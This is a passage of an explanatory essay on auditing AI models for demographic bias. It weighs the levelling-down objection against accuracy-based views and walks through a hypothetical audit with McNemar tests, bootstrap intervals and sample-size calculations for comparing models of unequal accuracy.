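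Disparity measures can also improve while results get worse in deployed systems. Under a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to reduce demographic disparities in who sees certain advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved the settlement's disparity measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not require the total number of views to stay the same.

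A weak model may always have been weak, rather than being levelled down. But an evaluator who recommends it over a stronger model because its gap is smaller produces the same effect as levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as a warning that a system may be harming groups differently, but object to using these measures to decide which model to deploy.

### The reply from people who value equality in itself

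Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, asks readers to compare a world where half the people are blind with one where everyone is. Someone who values equality in itself has to say that universal blindness is better in one respect. Critics find this absurd, because it is better for nobody. This is the levelling-down objection, which Derek Parfit named in a 1991 lecture, as Temkin notes elsewhere.

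Temkin, who values equality in itself, replies that the objection assumes one situation can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. He grants that this assumption is widely accepted, but argues that we should reject it because it conflicts with the principle that how well people fare should match how well they have lived. Suppose saints and murderers each get what they deserve in one world, while in another the saints fare just as well and the murderers fare even better than the saints. Nobody is worse off in the second world, yet many people would call it less just. If justice can matter without benefiting anyone, so can equality. But Temkin also says that "Equality is not all that matters", and he would not blind anybody to achieve it.

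This reply implies that the 60–60 diagnostic model could be better than the 95–90 model in one respect and still be much worse overall. It is a good reason to treat the stronger model's bias as a real fault, even though patients in Y would do worse with the weaker one, but it doesn't justify deploying the weaker model.

US courts have sometimes gone further and accepted levelling down as a remedy. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), in which men sought social security benefits that were available to wives and widows but not to husbands and widowers. In reasoning close to the invariance view, the Supreme Court located the injury in the stigma of unequal treatment, so either extending the benefits to men or withdrawing them from women could cure it.

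But identical treatment can also be insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the Supreme Court let the closure stand. Neither Black nor white residents could then use a public pool, but it would be strange to say the city had begun to treat its Black residents fairly.

Levelling down can also serve as a temporary tactic. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts considered same-sex marriage. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could withhold a model that works well for only one group, to press for a better one. Levelling down may also be justified when a benefit is scarce and one group has more than its share. Accuracy is rarely scarce, since a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent a correct diagnosis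 for another.

### A stable classifier can still fail one group

The choice between views would matter less if invariance reliably led to equal results for different groups. In a study that first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Jung and colleagues tested whether it does. Classifiers had to recognize blond hair in a standard collection of celebrity photographs and smiling in another collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild.

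An image generator edited the photographs, following the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. Five annotators checked the results using a list of features that included facial hair, jawline and skin texture. The generator tended to remove make-up when it made women look like men, so the annotators were told not to reject a pair for that alone. A pair needed at least three votes to pass. Of the 720 celebrity pairs, 230 passed, as did 144 of the 632 pairs from the other collection. Five new annotators then judged that the edit had changed the person's apparent sex correctly in at least 96 percent of the surviving pairs.

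However, the filter removed 80 percent of the celebrity pairs that began with a man, compared with 57 percent of those that began with a woman. As a result, about two-thirds of the pairs in the final test started as photographs of women.

The researchers also proved a limit on how unequal an invariant classifier's results can be. It concerns features that go along with sex but that sex does not cause, such as hair length. Under their assumptions about how such features are related, a classifier that never changes its answer when sex is edited satisfies

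difference between men and women ≤ average of the largest changes that hair length can cause

The left side is the difference in how often the classifier gives a label to men and to women who have the same true label. The right side is the largest change in the probability of that label that different hair could produce, averaged over the ways the relevant feature, such as a smile, can look. If hair length has no influence, men and women get equal results. If it has a large influence, the results may be very unequal, though the theorem doesn't imply that they must be.

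Editing a person's jaw and beard but not their hair can't reveal that a classifier relies on hair length. Such a classifier gives both versions the same answer and passes, but it may still make more mistakes about blond men than about blond women, because most of the men have short hair.

The measurements on the celebrity photographs fit this explanation. The last column shows the largest difference between men and women with the same true hair colour.

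| Training method | Accuracy | Flip rate, sex edited | Flip rate, hair length edited | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Training to give both versions the same output | 94.1% | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 93.1% | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

Training for invariance cut the flip rate by three-quarters but did not reduce the difference between men and women, and may have increased it. One likely reason is that a classifier that can no longer use a person's jaw or beard relies more on hair length. Jung and colleagues got better results by training a new classifier to match the average of an ordinary classifier's outputs for the two versions, because the ordinary classifier depended less on hair length.

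A method can also narrow the gap between groups without making answers much more stable. On the smiling task, one method designed to equalize results between groups reduced the difference between men and women from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the flip rate fell only from 18.1 to 16.1 percent. These are small classifiers doing simple tasks, and 2.5 percent of 230 pairs is only about six photographs. Even so, the results show that invariance and equal performance do not always improve together in practice.

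These results are also a reason not to use overall accuracy on the service view. The ordinary classifier was right 95.5 percent of the time despite a 47-point difference between men and women, which is possible because few of the men in the collection are blond.

### Narrower gaps and lower accuracy

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, turned the objection to levelling down into a test. They first trained an ordinary classifier without any fairness requirement and tuned it carefully. A method for reducing bias does no harm if, for every group,

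average error with the method ≤ average error of the tuned baseline

A method does harm if even one group's average error rises. The benchmark covers 13 methods and seven image datasets, six of which show people or their skin. It sorts methods into those that improve accuracy for both groups, those that help the worse-served group at the other's expense, those that make both groups worse off, and those that help only the group that was already ahead.

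Three methods usually made both groups worse off. FIS, which changes the mix of training data, did so on six of the seven collections. GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups during training, and GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the most errors, each did so on five. Making both groups worse off did not always narrow the gap between them, and FIS widened it on five collections.

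The clearest examples of gaps that narrowed only because accuracy fell come from classifiers that had to recognize cancer in photographs of skin lesions from younger and older patients. Each score is the percentage of the time a classifier rates a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one, so guessing would give 50.

| Method | Overall score | Worse-served age group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
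| Tuned baseline | 88.4 | 84.7 | 4.1 |
| Bias Mimicking | 89.5 | 86.5 | 3.0 |
| FIS | 86.0 | 83.0 | 3.1 |
| GapReg | 85.0 | 82.6 | 3.1 |
| MCDP | 83.0 | 80.3 | 3.1 |

All four methods narrowed the gap by about a point. Bias Mimicking, which also changes the mix of training data, did so by improving results for both age groups, while the other three worsened results for both. MCDP, which like GapReg penalizes differences between groups, lowered the worse-served group's results by more than 4 points. An evaluator who saw only the gaps could not tell these methods apart. Similarly, when classifiers predicted people's ethnicity, GroupDRO narrowed the gap between men and women from 0.9 to 0.6 points but lowered accuracy for both by more than a point.

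RandAugment, which makes random changes to training images, was the most successful method, although it was not designed to reduce bias. Tan and colleagues report that it improved results for both groups on all seven collections. The gap between the groups still grew on five of them, by less than a point each time, because the group that was already ahead gained more. Judged by the gap alone, RandAugment made results slightly less fair on those five.

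The benchmark defines harm by comparing a method with a baseline, so the definition can't be used to judge whether the baseline is good enough. If the best ordinary classifier is right 60 percent of the time for both groups, keeping it counts as harming nobody. The definition is also strict. A method that raised one group's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent and lowered the other's from 96 to 95 would count as harmful, though many people would welcome the change. Minimum rates of the kind Mittelstadt and colleagues propose avoid both problems, but someone has to set the minimum.

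### Where the views agree and where they don't

Under all three views, a model passes if it is accurate for every group and almost never changes its answer when the person's apparent group changes, and it fails if it does badly for one group because of its apparent race. A small accuracy gap is not enough to pass under any of them. The invariance view requires a low flip rate, because losses and gains in accuracy can cancel out in the gap. The service view requires high accuracy for each group, and the two-number view requires both.

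They differ when the more accurate model is also the more sensitive one. Suppose a test has four equally common diagnoses, and the three models from earlier produce these results.

| Model | Accuracy for X and Y | Flip rate | Rank on the invariance view | Rank on the service view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis every time | 25% and 25% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| Stable but weak | 60% and 60% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
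| Accurate but biased | 95% and 90% | 7% | 3 | 1 |

The rankings are opposite. The two-number view gives no ranking until someone decides how much accuracy the task requires. If the minimum is 85 percent for each group, only the most accurate model qualifies, and its bias still needs fixing. If the minimum is 50 percent, the two most accurate models qualify, and the choice between them depends on how much accuracy to give up for a lower flip rate. For a medical diagnosis, 30 points or more would be a great deal of accuracy to lose.

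Real models can produce the same kind of conflict. Tan and colleagues asked multimodal models whether a person's face was visible in a photograph. LLaVA-1.6 34B was right about 58 percent of the time for one gender and 59 percent for the other, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B was right 64 and 70 percent of the time. LLaVA's gap is much smaller, but Qwen is more accurate for both men and women, so it is better on the service view. The photographs show different people, so a flip rate can't be calculated, and LLaVA's small gap doesn't show that it would do better on the invariance view. LLaVA's accuracy is also low. About 67 percent of the photographs have the same correct answer, so a model that always gave that answer would be more accurate than LLaVA and nearly as accurate as Qwen.

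## Comparing models of unequal accuracy: a worked audit

Choosing between an accurate but biased model and an inaccurate but stable one makes sense only if the inaccurate model is in fact stable. A hypothetical audit of Models A and B shows how hard that can be to establish.

The evaluator collects 1,000 photographs of people at work and writes a four-option question about each, such as which tool the person is holding. An image editor then makes two versions of every photograph: a demographic edit, which replaces the person with someone of another race, and a control edit, which replaces the person with someone else of the same race. Both models answer the question about the original and both edits.

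Before seeing any answers, the evaluator also decides that an effect would matter if it reached 10 percent of a model's above-chance accuracy. Few people set such a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original, and none came with a numerical margin chosen in advance.

### The demographic edit alone

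| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 230 |
| Only original right | 150 | 140 |
| Only edited right | 30 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 550 |
| Original accuracy | 85% | 37% |
| Edited accuracy | 73% | 31% |
| **Accuracy gap** | **12 points** | **6 points** |
| **Loss among items first answered correctly** | **17.6%** (150 of 850) | **37.8%** (140 of 370) |
| **Chance-adjusted drop** | **20%** (12 of 60 points) | **50%** (6 of 12 points) |

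Model A looks twice as sensitive as Model B by the accuracy gap, but less than half as sensitive by the other two measures. The ranking reverses because B's accuracy was so low before the edit. The gap shows how many extra mistakes the edit causes, which is 120 per 1,000 pictures for A and 60 for B. The chance-adjusted drop shows how much of each model's ability survives the edit.

B's loss of 37.8 percent would be even higher if B made a new guess each time, as in the earlier example, but here it repeats many of its guesses.

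### Adding the control edit

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after the control edit | 82% | 32% |
| Cost of the control edit | 3 points | 5 points |
| Cost of the demographic edit | 12 points | 6 points |
| **Excess due to the demographic edit** | **9 points** | **1 point** |
| **Excess after chance adjustment** | **15%** (9 of 60 points) | **8%** (1 of 12 points) |

Now A looks more sensitive again. B loses five of its six points even when the new person is of the same race, so most of its loss comes from a general weakness on edited pictures. A does fairly well with a new person of the same race but loses another 9 points when that person's race is different.

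The individual answers fit this explanation. Of B's 370 originally correct answers, 130 become wrong under the control edit, almost as many as the 140 that become wrong under the demographic edit. For A, the counts are 80 and 150. Subtracting the control count from the demographic count also removes most of the effect of luck, because B loses lucky guesses under either edit. A's flip rate rises from 17 percent under the control edit to 22 percent under the demographic edit, while B's rises only from 50 to 52 percent.

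But the floor effect applies here too, because B is only 7 points above chance after the control edit. Even if changing race had reduced B's accuracy to chance, its excess would have been 7 points, less than A's 9. The chance-adjusted figures also depend on the denominator. If we divide each model's excess by its remaining points above chance after the control edit, 57 for A and 7 for B, we get 16 and 14 percent, which are nearly equal. The second reversal is therefore much less secure than the first, even before allowing for sampling error.

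### Testing the differences

McNemar's test, introduced earlier for yes-or-no decisions, can also check whether an edit changes accuracy by more than luck would. It then uses only the items on which correctness changes, since items that a model gets right twice or wrong twice provide no evidence about which version is harder. The test statistic is

*z* = (right to wrong − wrong to right) / √(right to wrong + wrong to right)

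By chance alone, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5 percent of the time. For A, *z* is 120/√180, or 8.9, and for B it is 60/√220, or 4.0, so both models clearly lose accuracy.

With so many changes, it makes no difference which version of the test the evaluator uses, but in smaller audits it can. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of a cancer treatment after which 16 patients newly met the criteria for complete response and 6 no longer met them. The exact version of the test gives a *p*-value of 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, while the mid-*p* version gives 0.035. They recommend the mid-*p* version because the exact one misses too many real effects.

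A significant result for the demographic edit doesn't show that race caused the loss. To check whether it did, the evaluator applies the same test to the two edited versions. Model A answers 140 items correctly only after the control edit and 50 only after the demographic edit, so *z* is 6.5. For Model B the counts are 115 and 105, and *z* is 0.7. Chance could easily explain the difference for B, but the difference for A is far too large for that.

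A bootstrap gives an interval for a ratio such as the chance-adjusted drop, which McNemar's test doesn't. The evaluator draws 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratio. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95 percent of the ratios form the interval. Each draw must keep all the answers to an item together, as Yang and colleagues did when they compared gender swaps with paraphrases.

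If several items come from one photograph, as in the photo-location benchmark, the evaluator should resample whole photographs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason and cites an estimate that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small.

The table gives approximate 95 percent intervals for the audit. The last column assumes that A's losses and B's losses fall on unrelated items. In a real audit, the bootstrap would use both models' answers to the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains that this pairing makes a comparison more precise when the two models' results are positively correlated.

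| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | 12 points (9 to 15) | 6 points (3 to 9) | A higher by 6 (2 to 10) |
| Chance-adjusted drop | 20% (16 to 24) | 50% (29 to 71) | B higher by 30 (9 to 51) |
| Excess over the control edit | 9 points (6 to 12) | 1 point (−2 to 4) | A higher by 8 (4 to 12) |
| Chance-adjusted excess | 15% (11 to 19) | 8% (−16 to 34) | A higher by 7 (−18 to 31) |

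A has a larger gap than B, but B has a larger chance-adjusted drop. Both differences are statistically significant, and they are compatible because the gap and the drop measure different things. The final row doesn't establish which model is more sensitive to race. A's excess is significant and B's is not, but the interval for the difference between them runs from −18 to 31, so B could be much more sensitive than A or much less.

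### Why B's ratio is so uncertain

The audit measures B's excess to within about 2.9 percentage points, almost as precisely as A's (about 2.6). But dividing each excess by the model's above-chance accuracy makes the result much less precise for B, because an error of 2.9 points is 24 percent of B's 12 points of above-chance accuracy, while an error of 2.6 points is only about 4 percent of A's 60.

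The problem gets worse as accuracy approaches chance. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains that if the denominator is not significantly different from zero, a correct confidence interval for the ratio is unbounded. This would happen to a model with an original accuracy of 27 percent on 1,000 items. A standard bootstrap would still give two finite limits, which could be badly wrong.

Health economists have the same difficulty when they divide a treatment's cost by the years of life gained and the gain is close to zero. *Regression methods for cost-effectiveness analysis with different censoring times or terminating events* recommends examining costs and gains together instead of relying on an interval for their ratio. An evaluator can similarly plot each model's excess against its above-chance accuracy.

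### How many items would settle it

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of models that answer questions about videos, uses a simple formula for the smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80 percent of the time:

2.802 × √(share of items on which correctness differs / number of items)

B answers one edited version correctly and the other incorrectly on 22 percent of items, so the smallest excess detectable with 1,000 items is 4.2 points, or 35 percent of B's above-chance accuracy. For A, it is 3.9 points, or 6 percent of above-chance accuracy. This audit could therefore miss a demographic effect that removed a quarter of B's above-chance accuracy.

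Detecting a true excess of 1 point in B would take about 17,000 items. Estimating B's chance-adjusted excess to within 5 percentage points would take about 24,000.

Failing to find an effect in B doesn't show that B has no material bias. To show that, the whole interval has to lie within the margin. A margin of 10 percent is 6 points for A but only 1.2 for B. If neither model had any true excess, an audit would need about 550 items for an 80 percent chance of clearing A, and about 16,000 for the same chance of clearing B. If B's true excess were 1 point, just inside its margin, the audit would need about 430,000 items.

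Singh's formula for this kind of calculation gives about 9,400 items for B, which is too few. Even with the less demanding 90 percent interval that Singh uses, an unbiased model would pass an audit of that size only about 60 percent of the time, because both ends of the interval have to fall inside the margin.

Singh also argues that the number of items needed depends on how often answers change, not on how hard the questions are. With a margin of 2 points, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needed 2,164 items, while GPQA, a harder science test, needed 749. The argument holds for a margin fixed in points. But when the margin is a share of above-chance accuracy, harder questions shrink it by lowering accuracy, so the number of items needed depends heavily on difficulty.

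The evaluator won't know in advance how often correctness will change, and a small pilot is a poor guide. *Instability Floors* estimated how many cases would be expected to produce 25 changed decisions, and got 184 from a pilot of four cases but 289 from sixteen. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a solution from clinical trials. Partway through a trial, researchers count the pairs with different outcomes without looking at which treatment did better, then adjust the sample size. An evaluator could do the same after the first few hundred items.

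### Making the comparison fairer

One option, described earlier, is to use only items that both models answer correctly before the edit. Here that would discard at least 630 of the 1,000 items, since B gets that many wrong, and leave mostly easy questions and B's lucky guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tightened a similar filter until it kept only items that every model solved. It warns that this can remove the items that best distinguish strong models from weak ones.

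Sorting items by difficulty keeps more of them. A common method is item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) applied it to 12 language models on a common-sense test, using a version in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. For questions with four options, that chance should level off at 25 percent, the rate expected from random guessing, instead of zero as items get harder.

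The evaluator could then compare A on hard items with B on easy ones, choosing groups on which each model is right about 60 percent of the time. But the models would be answering different questions, and each group would contain only a fraction of the items. With 200 items in a group, the uncertainty in percentage points would more than double.

The difficulty estimates should also come from other models or earlier runs. If the evaluator picks B's "easy" items from the audit's own answers, many will be items that B guessed correctly by luck, and its accuracy on them will fall whatever the edit. Good estimates also take a lot of computation. *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that estimates from a single way of prompting a model had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 would be perfect. On three benchmarks, averaging over 32 ways of prompting raised reliability to at least 0.91 wherever it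 had been 0.2 or more.

Giving B easier questions would help most. If its original accuracy rose to 70 percent and its answers changed as often as before, the uncertainty in its chance-adjusted excess would fall from about ±24 percentage points to about ±6. Reaching the same precision at the present difficulty would take about 14,000 items. However, the result would describe B only on easy questions, and A would probably score too close to perfect on them for its results to be very informative.

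Research on people provides tentative evidence of that risk. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* found smaller impairments on tasks with nearly perfect scores than on others (0.57 versus 0.68 standard deviations), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Psychologists sometimes match two tasks for difficulty before comparing groups of unequal ability. *The Perfect Match!* describes researchers who prepared a social and a non-social picture-matching task that were equally hard for typically developing people, then gave both to autistic people. An evaluator could similarly adjust the control edit until it reduced the accuracy of a panel of other models as much as the demographic edit did. But if the whole panel were biased, this adjustment would build the bias into the control and hide it.

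Repeated runs reduce the noise from models that answer at random. Running every version five times would raise the number of answers in this audit from 6,000 to 30,000. This would be nearly as good as having five times as many items if B's changes between versions are mostly guesswork, but it would add nothing if B gives the same answers every time. Rerunning the originals once would show which case is closer to the truth. If the rerun changed 8 percent of A's answers and 38 percent of B's, for example, much of B's instability would be random and extra runs would be worthwhile.

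The evaluator should average the runs for each item, not count each run as a new item. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts standard errors for repeated runs and corrects for the number of comparisons when there are many models or groups. The evaluator could also take a majority vote. In *Instability Floors*, a vote over five runs removed 39 percent of the main model's disagreement with itself. But the audit would then describe the model with voting, which may not be how people use it.

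### When to report "not measurable"

A small or non-significant excess can come from a fair model or from an audit that couldn't have found bias. The following rule separates the two cases, given a control edit and a margin chosen in advance, here 10 percent of above-chance accuracy.

1. If original accuracy is less than three standard errors above chance, report "not measurable". Use accuracy without the image in place of chance if it is higher.
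2. Otherwise, calculate the 95 percent interval for the chance-adjusted excess.
   - If it lies entirely within 10 percent of zero, report "no material effect on accuracy".
   - If it lies entirely above 10 percent, report "material loss of accuracy".
   - If it lies above zero but includes 10 percent, report "some loss, size uncertain".
   - If it includes zero and extends beyond the margin, report "not measurable".

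Model B passes step 1, because 37 percent is nearly eight standard errors above chance. But its interval, −16 to 34 percent, includes both no effect and an effect more than three times the margin, so its verdict is "not measurable". Model A's interval, 11 to 19 percent, lies just above the margin, so its verdict is "material loss of accuracy".

The rule also has to work for other kinds of model. A model that always picks the third option is right 25 percent of the time and fails step 1, though its gap and flip rate are both zero. If B could get 33 percent right without seeing the pictures, it would also fail step 1, because its accuracy with them would be only 4 points higher. A model with 90 percent accuracy, an excess of 1 point and few changed answers would have an interval of about −2 to 5 percent, so it would pass.

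Official statisticians already withhold figures in this way. The US National Center for Health Statistics judges percentages by their sample size and the width of their confidence intervals, and in *Health, United States* it replaces unreliable ones with an asterisk. In tests of hiring, lending and medical decisions, Morla and colleagues set aside six ratios whose denominators were close to zero. They criticize their own cut-off of a quarter of a point because they used it for both a 100-point scale and 5-point scales. Measuring the distance from chance in standard errors avoids that problem.

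A result of "not measurable" must not count as a pass, because developers could then avoid an unfavourable verdict by testing weak models on a few hard questions. The evaluator can still check whether B's wrong answers move towards a stereotype, since this doesn't require B to be accurate.

### What to report

Two models with the same accuracy can get different items right. Singh compared compressed language models with their originals in 1,707 tests and found 145 in which accuracy was the same. In 128 of those, the compressed model got different items right. A useful report therefore includes how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, and enough information to judge whether the audit could have found a bias. Publishing the answers to individual items lets others check what the report leaves out.

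| Minimum to report | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25% | 25% |
| Original accuracy | 85% | 37% |
| Accuracy after the control and demographic edits | 82%, 73% | 32%, 31% |
| Answers the demographic edit spoiled and corrected | 150, 30 | 140, 80 |
| Flip rate when rerun, after the control edit and after the demographic edit | 8%, 17%, 22% | 38%, 50%, 52% |
| Chance-adjusted excess, with 95% interval | 15% (11 to 19) | 8% (−16 to 34) |
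| Margin set in advance | 10% | 10% |
| Items tested, and items needed to clear an unbiased model | 1,000; about 550 | 1,000; about 16,000 |
| Verdict | Material loss of accuracy | Not measurable |
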